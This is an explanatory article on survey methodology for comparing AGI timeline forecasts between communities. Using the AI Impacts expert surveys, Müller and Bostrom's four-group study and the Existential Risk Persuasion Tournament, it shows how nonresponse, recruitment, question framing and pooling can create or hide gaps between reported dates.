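# How nonresponse, selection and aggregation affect comparisons of AGI timelines between communities

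## What lies behind a community's AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do all the work that people can do. An AGI timeline is the set of probabilities that a person or group gives to AGI having arrived by each year. Surveys and forecasting panels collect timelines from machine-learning researchers, AI-safety researchers, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and others. Readers tend to compare these communities by one year from each timeline, usually the year by which the community gives AGI a 50% chance. They often take the difference between two such years as a difference in opinion.

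AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among authors at leading AI conferences. Its latest wave ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Respondents' 50% date was 2042, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates, from a survey in April and May 2026. The median was 2050 for a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and 2047 for superforecasters.

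The conference authors' date for AGI is eight years earlier than that of the institute's experts, but the two organisations asked about different events. AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its dates assume that this happens before 2100. The first event is harder in most respects but has the earlier date, so either the two communities disagree by more than eight years or something other than opinion has moved the dates.

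### From a list of authors to a year

The 2023 wave of the ESPAI has the fullest public record, so it is the best one to follow from start to finish.

A survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people the organisers can invite. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its frame as everyone who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The organisers found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%, so roughly 1,700 had no chance to answer.

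AI Impacts then put the addresses in random order and piloted the invitation, offering payment to 1,003 people but not to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered $50 to everyone. The survey's lead researcher, Grace (2025), explains in *FAQ* that the email gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This wording was meant to give people with strong views about AI risk less reason to accept or decline.

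Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed. The organisers received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459, a response rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. If the people who answered hold different opinions from those who did not, the results have nonresponse bias.

Not everyone who answered received the same question about human-level AI. The software sent respondents at random to one of two versions:

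- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists once machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people.
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** exists once it is possible to build, for each occupation, machines that do the whole job better than people and for less money.

Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the two questions were presented differently. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. The FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name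 an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 people and the FAOL question by 774.

The published HLMI date rests on about 8% of the authors in the frame. The drop from 18,459 to 2,778 reflects people's own decisions, which may be related to their opinions. Most of the drop from 2,778 to 1,714 comes from random assignment, since 774 people answered the FAOL version instead. This makes the result noisier but does not bias it. The other 290 people appear in neither count. If they skipped the question or left the survey early, their absence could also be related to their opinions.

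Each respondent then gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, AI Impacts supplied the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent filled in the number of years until each was reached. In the fixed-years form, AI Impacts supplied the years (10, 20 and 40 from the survey date for HLMI; 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL), and the respondent filled in the probabilities. Each person kept the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

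Three points are not yet a timeline. For that an analyst needs a probability curve, known in statistics as a cumulative distribution function: for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can only rise or stay level, and the person's 50% date is the year at which it reaches one half. AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. With t as years from the survey, the curve is

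F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) bᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/b) dx,

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that here keeps the total probability at 1. The fitting procedure chooses the shape k and the scale b so that the squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's probabilities add up to as little as possible.

The median answers to the fixed-probabilities HLMI question, as tabulated by Adamczewski (2024) in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 5, 20 and 50 years. For a respondent who gave these answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and b = 16.9 years has the values 10%, 50% and 88% at those points. The fit is close but not exact, because two adjustable numbers cannot match three arbitrary points. Some fits are much worse. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave 90% at 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%.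 Even so, he found that replacing the gamma with a curve through all three points makes only a small difference to the combined result.

The last steps are to pool the curves and read off a year. AI Impacts used mean pooling, which averages everyone's probabilities for each year; median pooling, which takes the middle probability instead, can give a different date. With n respondents the pooled curve is

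F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

For HLMI in the 2023 survey, this curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The headline date of 2047 is therefore the year in which the average of 1,714 fitted probabilities reaches 50%. The year by which half of the researchers expect HLMI may be different, and perhaps no respondent would give 2047 as their own estimate.

### The four waves

Since 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators have asked a growing list of people nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first wave, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second. The dates below for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and everything about the fourth comes from Portfolio.

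| Wave | Authors invited | Contacted | Responses | HLMI at 50% | FAOL at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | six venues, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | six venues, 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2022 the organisers and another survey team split the two conferences' authors at random, so the organisers invited only some of them. The HLMI date from the 2022 survey is 2060 in the journal article but 2059 on AI Impacts' original page, which gives the wait as 36.6 years. For 2024, the analysis covers 1,580 of the 2,052 responses, because the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

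The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The wait until that date shrank from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. In 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six that year, but the new invitees do not seem to explain the change. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the two old ones had similar opinions.

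Question wording also shifts these dates, by as much as most gaps between communities. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. The forms were assigned at random, so a real difference of opinion between the two halves is very unlikely to explain the gap. Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) makes an even larger difference. The date for FAOL was 69 years later than for HLMI in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reworded the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts regards much of that survey's data as not directly comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),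 a review of forecasting methods, also lists large framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. Comparing two groups therefore requires the same event, the same question form and preferably the same survey date. The 2042 and 2050 estimates differ on all three.

### What a gap is made of

Suppose that two surveys do put the same question to two communities, A and B, at the same time. Their published dates can still differ for several reasons, and it helps to write these down separately. For either community, let

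- T be the 50% date that would result if every member answered and the analyst used one agreed method of calculation;
- S be the selection error, the average shift in that date because the people who end up in the data are not typical of the community;
- C be the further shift that arises when the analyst uses the survey's own method instead of the agreed one;
- E be the sampling error, the part due to the luck of who happened to be drawn.

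The published date is T + S + C + E. Subtracting A's date from B's gives

reported gap = (T_B − T_A) + (S_B − S_A) + (C_B − C_A) + (E_B − E_A),

or in words: difference in opinion, plus difference in selection error, plus difference in calculation, plus sampling error. An invented example shows how much the last three terms can do.

| | Community A | Community B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's opinion, agreed method (T) | 2045 | 2045 | 0 |
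| Selection error (S) | −4 | +1 | +5 |
| Calculation (C) | −2 | +5 | +7 |
| Sampling error (E) | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Published date | 2040 | 2050 | +10 |

The published dates are ten years apart even though the communities agree completely. The same errors could also reverse a real difference. If the members of A really put the 50% date at 2049, four years later than B, the published dates would be 2044 for A and 2050 for B, and A would appear to expect AGI six years sooner than B.

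The formula includes only differences between the surveys. If the respondents in both surveys leaned four years early, both dates would be wrong, but the gap between them would still be right. A known bias in one survey therefore does not prove that a comparison is misleading. That depends on whether the other survey has the same bias to the same degree.

Each of the three unwanted terms has a counterpart in the ESPAI. On selection, Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 wave think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. This under-representation would be part of S if the target were the opinion of the whole AI research profession, and its size in years is unknown. On calculation, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers by combining the HLMI and FAOL responses and using median pooling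 and more flexible curves, and got a 50% date of 2073 instead of 2047. Much of that shift could come from including the FAOL answers, which is a choice about the question as well as the arithmetic.

Sampling error is the easiest of the three to handle, since it shrinks as the number of respondents grows and an analyst can estimate it from the data. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval around their pooled curve, which is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They attribute this to the larger sample and caution that respondents' predictions did not converge. The interval also does not measure selection error. Ten thousand answers from an unrepresentative part of a community would give a precise estimate of only that part's opinion.

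In practice, analysts observe only the reported gap and must estimate the terms on the right from other evidence. The terms can also interact. For example, a pooling method that is sensitive to extreme answers will shift the date further if people with extreme opinions are the most likely to respond. The sum still holds because C is measured on the people who answered, but a correction for C from one survey may not fit another.

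### A difference and its cause

Even a perfect estimate of the first term would show only whether the two communities differ. Many people who cite such gaps want to make the stronger claim that belonging to a community changes when its members expect AGI, so that the same person would have predicted a different date after joining a different community.

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves of the ESPAI, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. The cause is unknown. Studying in Asia may lead people to earlier dates, but the two groups may also differ in age, research area or employer, any of which could produce the same result. With AI-safety researchers, the influence may also run the other way, because someone who already thinks AGI is close has more reason to go into safety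 work.

The evidence for an effect of the question forms is stronger because AI Impacts assigned the forms at random. People are not assigned to careers or universities at random, so causal claims about communities need other support, such as forecasts from the same people before and after they join. A policymaker who wants to know what machine-learning researchers think can use the difference between communities without knowing its cause, but a critic who argues that life inside the AI-safety community distorts its members' judgement about timelines needs evidence of a causal effect.

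## How the groups being compared are recruited and labelled

Selection error can arise before anyone declines an invitation. Organisers decide whom to invite, and they or their readers decide how to label the participants. Both decisions can change the AGI timeline attributed to a community.

### Lists, panels and volunteers

To represent a large group, survey organisers can invite everyone on an existing list, as the ESPAI does with conference authors. Grace prefers this to picking people by reputation or letting a survey spread from person to person. Because the list's membership is known, a reader can see whom the results should describe and how many of those people answered. The ESPAI's results can represent people who published at certain venues in a certain year. That group excludes engineers who published nothing that year, and a student with one co-authored paper has the same weight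 in it as the head of a laboratory.

Other organisers choose experts individually and ask them to join a panel, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2050 date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study with another panel, of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers in between. Almost all of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced three or more substantive works on it. Of those who stated their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) at frontier AI companies. Different entry criteria would have produced a different mix of experts and perhaps different answers. A panel's answers show what its members think, and are weaker evidence of the views of other people who meet the same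 criteria and would have agreed to join.

The third way to recruit a group is to accept volunteers. Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* invites its readers to take the next edition of the survey it analyses. Nobody can count the people who saw such an invitation and ignored it, so the results describe only those who took part.

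A survey at a Harvard event about AI risk gives an idea of how unusual volunteers can be. The organisers adapted a question from the 2023 ESPAI about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers in the ESPAI gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already, but the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of asking for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from self-selection. The question was also about risk rather than dates.

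Sometimes a group's label is clear but its recruitment route is not. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, covers an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Of these, 22% thought that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. The ESPAI's respondents are also labelled "AI researchers", but their 50% date in the 2024 wave was 2042. Part of the gap must come from the definition, because the poll required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Participants had to have published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, but any of the three routes could have recruited people who met that condition. Unless the route is known, the results can't be generalized beyond the 103 respondents.

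### One questionnaire, four groups

The surveys above differ in both their questions and their recruitment. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, removed the difference in questions by sending the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked respondents by which years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom called this "high-level machine intelligence", but it is easier to achieve than the ESPAI's HLMI.

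| Group | Source | Answered | Response rate | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | Participants in two linked conferences on AGI, Oxford, December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
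| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group's 50% date is eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' dates. Its members attended conferences for people who want the field to pursue general intelligence directly, so the earlier date is unsurprising. The PT-AI group was mostly theoretical and often critical of claims that progress would be easy, but its date is close to those of the two technical groups, EETN and TOP100.

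The groups were also recruited differently. Müller had organised the PT-AI conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI ones, so members of these two groups knew who was asking them to take part. Most people in the other groups probably did not, and Müller and Bostrom think this explains the different response rates. They contacted the AGI group about ten days after its conferences but the PT-AI group more than a year after its own. The Greek association's members received the request through a mailing list instead of a personal email. The invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which could attract people interested in superintelligence and put off people who thought the idea silly.

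The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Suppose that the natural logarithms of people's waiting times follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.95, a plausible figure given how widely AI experts disagree. About two-thirds of people would then give a wait between 0.4 and 2.6 times the median. The standard error of the median log wait among n people is about 1.25 × 0.95 / √n, which is 0.14 for the AGI group and 0.22 for TOP100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.14² + 0.22²) = 0.26. The observed waits were about 27 and 37 years, a difference in logarithms of 0.31, or 1.2 standard errors. Two groups with identical opinions would differ by at least this much in nearly a quarter of such surveys. If the AGI group is compared with the other three combined, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed is about one in ten.

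Müller and Bostrom mention that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had asked a similar question at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. The 35 respondents' median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's in 2012. This gap is as large as the one between the AGI group and the most-cited authors, even though the 2011 audience overlapped with that of the AGI conferences.

Some differences between the four groups are too large to be due to chance. Among the AGI respondents, 46% chose whole brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer) as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, while nobody in TOP100 did. The AGI group also gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching the human level, compared with 50% for TOP100. The groups therefore held different outlooks, but the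 survey cannot show that those outlooks caused a gap in dates, or that the gap would remain if everyone had answered.

Recruitment also affected the combined date. The median 50% date for all 170 responses was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone and at least eight years earlier than for any other group. The AGI group was 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the responses. Weighting each group's median by its number of responses gives an average of 2045, while weighting by the number of people invited gives 2048. An average of medians is only a rough guide to the median of a combined group, but the three-year difference comes entirely from who answered. The 170 responses also count some people twice because they belonged to two groups.

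Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Only seven people ticked it for the 50% date, too few to move the median much, but 28 did for the 90% date. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers for the 90% date falls at about the 60th percentile of the years given, which is later than the published median of 2075.

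Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought AGI unlikely, or the idea confused, would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the PT-AI conference, refused with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group had, averaging 2025 for a 50% chance of AGI. The one from PT-AI gave a later date than the group's median, but one published figure implies 2083 and another 2103, so at least one is wrong. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, though they noted how small the sample was. The evidence is weaker than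 that wording suggests, since 25 of the 28 still did not answer and one of the three who did gave a date decades later than their group's median.

### Experts and superforecasters

The best-known comparison between experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

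The superforecasters qualified through their forecasting records, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the experts as specialists in fields relevant to existential risk. Those fields include nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. An AGI date attributed to "the experts" can therefore come largely from people who work in other fields, and only the AI specialists' forecasts can represent expert opinion on AI.

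The institute recruited its experts through existential-risk organisations, university departments, research laboratories, blogs and Twitter. It then screened the people who expressed interest, so the expert group was a selected panel drawn partly from volunteers. According to the tournament's full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to find ways to do the most good with limited resources, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

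This difference in membership could account for part of a gap in dates. Suppose that people with ties to effective altruism expect AGI 15 years sooner on average than people without them, and that this is equally true of experts and superforecasters. The difference between 42% and 9% would then make the experts' average date about 5 years earlier (0.33 × 15), even if expertise made no difference. Attending a meetup is a weak sign of anyone's opinions, so the real effect could be smaller. Whether the effect is an error depends on the target population. A figure of 42% could be about right for people who study existential risk, since they may well have close ties to effective altruism, but it would be far too high for a sample of AI researchers in general.

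Participants also drop out or put in less effort when a tournament lasts several months. One participant recalled that experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they exchanged arguments, and that no rule required them to post anything. The final forecasts therefore come disproportionately from people with spare time or a strong interest. If experts and superforecasters drop out at different rates, the gap between the two groups' forecasts can change from the first stage to the last without anyone changing their mind.

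The same problem affects the institute's follow-up survey, because only some of the tournament's participants answered it. A comparison between the two therefore mixes changes of opinion with changes in who answered. An analyst can avoid this by using only the people who answered both, but that sample is smaller and more committed.

Readers can also infer too much about accuracy from the labels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. A good record on short-range questions about other subjects is a reasonable basis for choosing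 a panel, but these results do not support treating the superforecasters' later AGI dates as a correction to the experts'.

### People the list leaves out

A list used as a sampling frame can omit members of the population of interest, which is called undercoverage. The opinions of the people left out cannot affect the result, however high the response rate is.

Frontier AI companies publish less and less at the six venues from which the ESPAI recruits, so the 2024 wave probably underrepresents their staff. This matters only to readers who take the survey to describe all AI researchers rather than those who publish at these venues.

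Undercoverage moves a pooled probability only if the missing people think differently. Let w be the share of the population missing from the list. For any year t, let F_list(t) be the average probability among people on the list, F_missing(t) the average among those left out, and F(t) the average for the whole population. Then

F_list(t) − F(t) = w × [F_list(t) − F_missing(t)].

Suppose that people on the survey's recruitment list give AGI a 35% chance by 2035, and people missing from it give 60%. If the missing people are a tenth of the profession, the survey's figure is 2.5 percentage points too low. With a pooled curve that rises two points a year, this makes the survey's AGI date about a year too late. If they are 30% of the profession, the figure is 7.5 points too low and the date is almost four years too late. These numbers are invented, and the real share of missing people is unknown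 because no register of AI researchers exists.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier-company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. If people who expect explosive growth also expect AGI sooner, a recruitment list with too few company researchers gives dates that are too late. The 25 interviews cannot establish how much too late, and they focused more on what follows the automation of AI research than on the date of AGI.

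Giving extra weight to the company researchers on the list would help only if staff who publish have the same opinions as colleagues who do not. That is doubtful, because a company may be most secretive about the work that most affects its researchers' expectations.

"Underrepresented" can also mean either too few relative to a group's share of the profession or too few relative to its influence. The ESPAI's organisers refer to a shortage of company researchers in their sample. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed people who work on AI safety and ethics, reports that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence. A survey that matches the profession's headcount can still underrepresent influential groups in this second sense. Each person should count once if the reader wants to know what most researchers expect. To learn what the people closest to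 the leading systems expect, a separate sample of them is more useful than a larger sample of everyone.

A list can also contain people who do not belong on it. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* leaves out the 23% of respondents that the organisers of the 2024 wave invited by mistake. Removing them was right whatever they thought, since they were outside the population, but it leaves the response rate uncertain. Portfolio's 10% rate divides all 2,052 responses by all 19,874 invitations. The rate among the intended invitees is still 10% if 23% of the invitations were also mistakes, but 8% if the only mistaken invitations were the 472 that produced a response.

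### Groups defined by what they think

Conference authors are easy to identify, but the AI-safety community has no equivalent list, so survey organisers have to decide who belongs to it. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey that was sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, many of them at AI-safety organisations, and 44 answered. The survey asked about existential risk, not about when AGI would arrive. A reader who compared the answers with other published estimates found them notably higher than most, including those from the ESPAI's organisers, but warned that the estimates used different definitions.

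*Studying People to Study AI* recruited participants from people who had attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and from the researchers' own professional networks, so its results describe the part of the community that the organisers know. The researchers also suspect that they missed people who are sceptical of studying human beings as a way of making AI safer, and infer that the real differences between disciplines are larger than the ones they found, but this is a guess about people who gave no data. Any claim about which way a sample of the AI-safety community is skewed calls for the same caution.

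*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project whose organisers grouped participants by opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through referrals from effective altruists and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

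This is a sensible way to study why people disagree, since people who agree have little to explain to one another. It cannot measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general, because the institute left out people with moderate views. It also kept experts who considered the risk negligible out of the concerned group and superforecasters who considered it high out of the sceptical group.

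Choosing people by their concern about risk can also create a gap in their timelines. Suppose that every AI researcher has a level of concern and a waiting time until AGI, and that the two have a modest correlation of 0.3: more concerned people tend to expect AGI sooner. Let ρ be this correlation and σ the standard deviation of the log waits, again 0.95. If an analyst divides the researchers into groups A and B by concern alone, the ratio of B's typical wait to A's is

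exp[ρσ(c_A − c_B)],

where c_A and c_B are the average levels of concern in the two groups, measured in standard deviations from the overall mean. The most concerned tenth of a normal distribution lies 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the other nine-tenths lie 0.195 below it. The difference is 1.95, so the ratio is exp(0.3 × 0.95 × 1.95) = 1.74.

If the typical expected wait for AGI is 20 years in the whole population, it is about 12 years for the most concerned tenth and 21 for everyone else. In a 2026 survey, the first group would give a date of 2038 and the second 2047. An analyst who called the first group "the AI-safety community" could report that it expects AGI nine years sooner than other researchers, but the size of that gap depends on the cutoff the analyst chose.

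| Groups compared | Difference in average concern (standard deviations) | Typical waits (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned half and less concerned half | 1.60 | 16 and 25 | 1.6 |
| Most concerned tenth and everyone else | 1.95 | 12 and 21 | 1.7 |
| Most concerned tenth and least concerned tenth | 3.51 | 12 and 33 | 2.7 |

The last row resembles the adversarial collaboration, where the organisers took people from both ends. The population and each person's forecast are the same in all three rows.

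These numbers assume that everyone answers, so nonresponse plays no part. "Typical" means the geometric mean, which is close to the median here. Concern and log waits are assumed to follow a joint normal distribution, so the link between them is equally strong at moderate and extreme levels of concern. The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. The ratio for the most concerned tenth falls to 1.2 if the correlation is 0.1 and rises to 2.5 if it is 0.5.

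The calculation also assumes that each person has a forecast before the analyst assigns them to a group, and that belonging to the group does not change it. The nine-year gap is still a real difference in opinion between the two groups, so a larger sample or a higher response rate would not remove it. An AI-safety organisation that hires people because they are worried about AI sorts people in much the same way as the analyst does, and its staff would tend to give earlier dates even if working there had no effect on their beliefs.

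## What a low response rate can do to a comparison

In the surveys of AI researchers listed below, between 78% and 96% of the people invited did not answer. Some critics see this as a reason to ignore the results, while AI Impacts regards its response rates as normal. A response rate alone doesn't show whether the people who didn't answer expect AGI at a different time from those who did. In a comparison of two communities, it also matters whether nonresponse distorts both results equally.

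### Response rates in surveys of AI researchers

| Survey | Responses | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 1,634 people contacted | 22% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | about 4,271 people contacted | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 working addresses | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052 | 19,874 addresses | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2,652 people who received the survey | 20% |
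| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | 6,323 people in the target population | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | roughly 100,000 people (implied) | 4% |

The counts for the Zhang and Michael surveys come from Grace and colleagues. Michael's survey went to computational linguists and is relevant here only for its response rate. The last row is based on Grace, who gives the 4% response rate and describes the survey as 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI.

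These rates have different denominators. The 15% for 2023 excludes addresses that failed. Including them gives 14%, and dividing by the roughly 21,800 names the organisers started with gives 13%. The 10% for 2024 includes failed addresses, so on the same basis the rate fell from 14% to 10%. Even this comparison is uncertain because some invitations went out by mistake in 2024.

Whether the response rate rose or fell between surveys can also depend on who counts as a respondent. In 2022, 738 people answered at least one question and 536 finished. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished. The response rate fell from 17% to 15% if everyone who answered a question counts, but rose from 13% to 14% if only those who finished do.

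Michael's 5% is a share of the whole target population, which may include people who never received an invitation. Grace says O'Donovan's team apparently excluded about 20% of completed surveys, but doesn't specify whether the 4% includes them. If it doesn't, about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

Surveys also lose some answers after people respond. In 2023, AI Impacts discarded about 1,360 of 17,793 answers about dates, or 8%, because the probabilities fell over time, a number was missing or the answer was incomplete. In 2022 it discarded 4%. These losses are much smaller than the 85% of people who never began the survey, but people who give incoherent probabilities could also have unusual views about AGI.

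### How nonresponse biases an average

Suppose that a community has N members. Member i would answer the survey with probability pᵢ and gives AI a probability yᵢ of arriving by 2040. Let p̄ and ȳ be the averages of these two quantities over the whole community. The survey should estimate ȳ, but members who are more likely to answer count for more in it. With many respondents, their average is close to

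(p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_N y_N) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

The covariance of p and y measures how far the two rise and fall together. It is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ), which equals the average of pᵢyᵢ minus p̄ȳ. The average of pᵢyᵢ is therefore p̄ȳ + Cov(p, y). Dividing this by the average response probability gives

respondents' average = ȳ + Cov(p, y) / p̄.

The last term is the nonresponse bias. It is zero if people's likelihood of answering is unrelated to their opinion, however few answer. Spam filters and busy weeks can reduce a response rate to 10% without biasing the result, provided they affect people with early and late timelines equally.

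A lower response rate does not necessarily increase the bias. If everyone becomes a third less likely to answer, p̄ and the covariance in the formula both fall by a third, so the bias stays the same. The bias grows if only people with late timelines become less likely to answer.

The formula also works for a share of people. In that case yᵢ is 1 for someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2040, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that 10% of researchers are concerned about AI risk and that 80% of them expect AI by 2040, compared with 40% of other researchers. The true share is

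0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%.

Now suppose that concerned researchers are three times as likely to answer. At an overall response rate of 15%, this means that 37.5% of them answer and 12.5% of the others do. Concerned researchers then make up 25% of the sample, and the survey shows

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

The covariance formula gives the same error. With two types of people, the covariance is the product of their shares of the population, the difference in their response probabilities and the difference in their opinions. Here that is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.009. Dividing by the overall response rate of 0.15 gives 0.06, or six percentage points.

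If concerned researchers are only 1.5 times as likely to answer, they make up 14% of the sample and the survey result is about 46%, so the bias is less than two points. Knowing whether the true ratio is closer to one or to three requires evidence about who answers, which the response rate alone doesn't provide.

To turn the error into years, suppose again that the share rises by two points a year, about the average slope of the 2023 HLMI curve up to its 50% date. An error of six points then makes the date three years too early, and an error of two points makes it one year too early.

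### From one survey to a gap

For two communities A and B, the difference between the respondents' averages is

reported difference = (ȳ_B − ȳ_A) + [Cov_B / p̄_B − Cov_A / p̄_A].

The term in square brackets is the part of the selection error that comes from nonresponse, measured in probability instead of years. It is zero when the two biases are equal. That can happen even if one survey has a 15% response rate and the other has 60%, while two surveys with 15% rates can have very different biases.

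Community A in the table below is the community from the example, where concerned people are three times as likely to answer. Its true share is 44%, and its survey shows 50%.

| Community B | B's true share | B's survey | True lead of A | Reported lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same opinions, no selection | 44% | 44% | 0 points | 6 points |
| Same opinions, concerned people 1.5 times as likely to answer | 44% | 46% | 0 points | 4 points |
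| Same opinions, concerned people 3 times as likely to answer | 44% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Slightly earlier timelines, no selection | 47% | 47% | −3 points | 3 points |

In the first row, a reader would conclude that A expects AI about three years sooner than B, although the two communities have identical opinions. In the last row, B expects AI sooner than A, but nonresponse reverses the apparent order.

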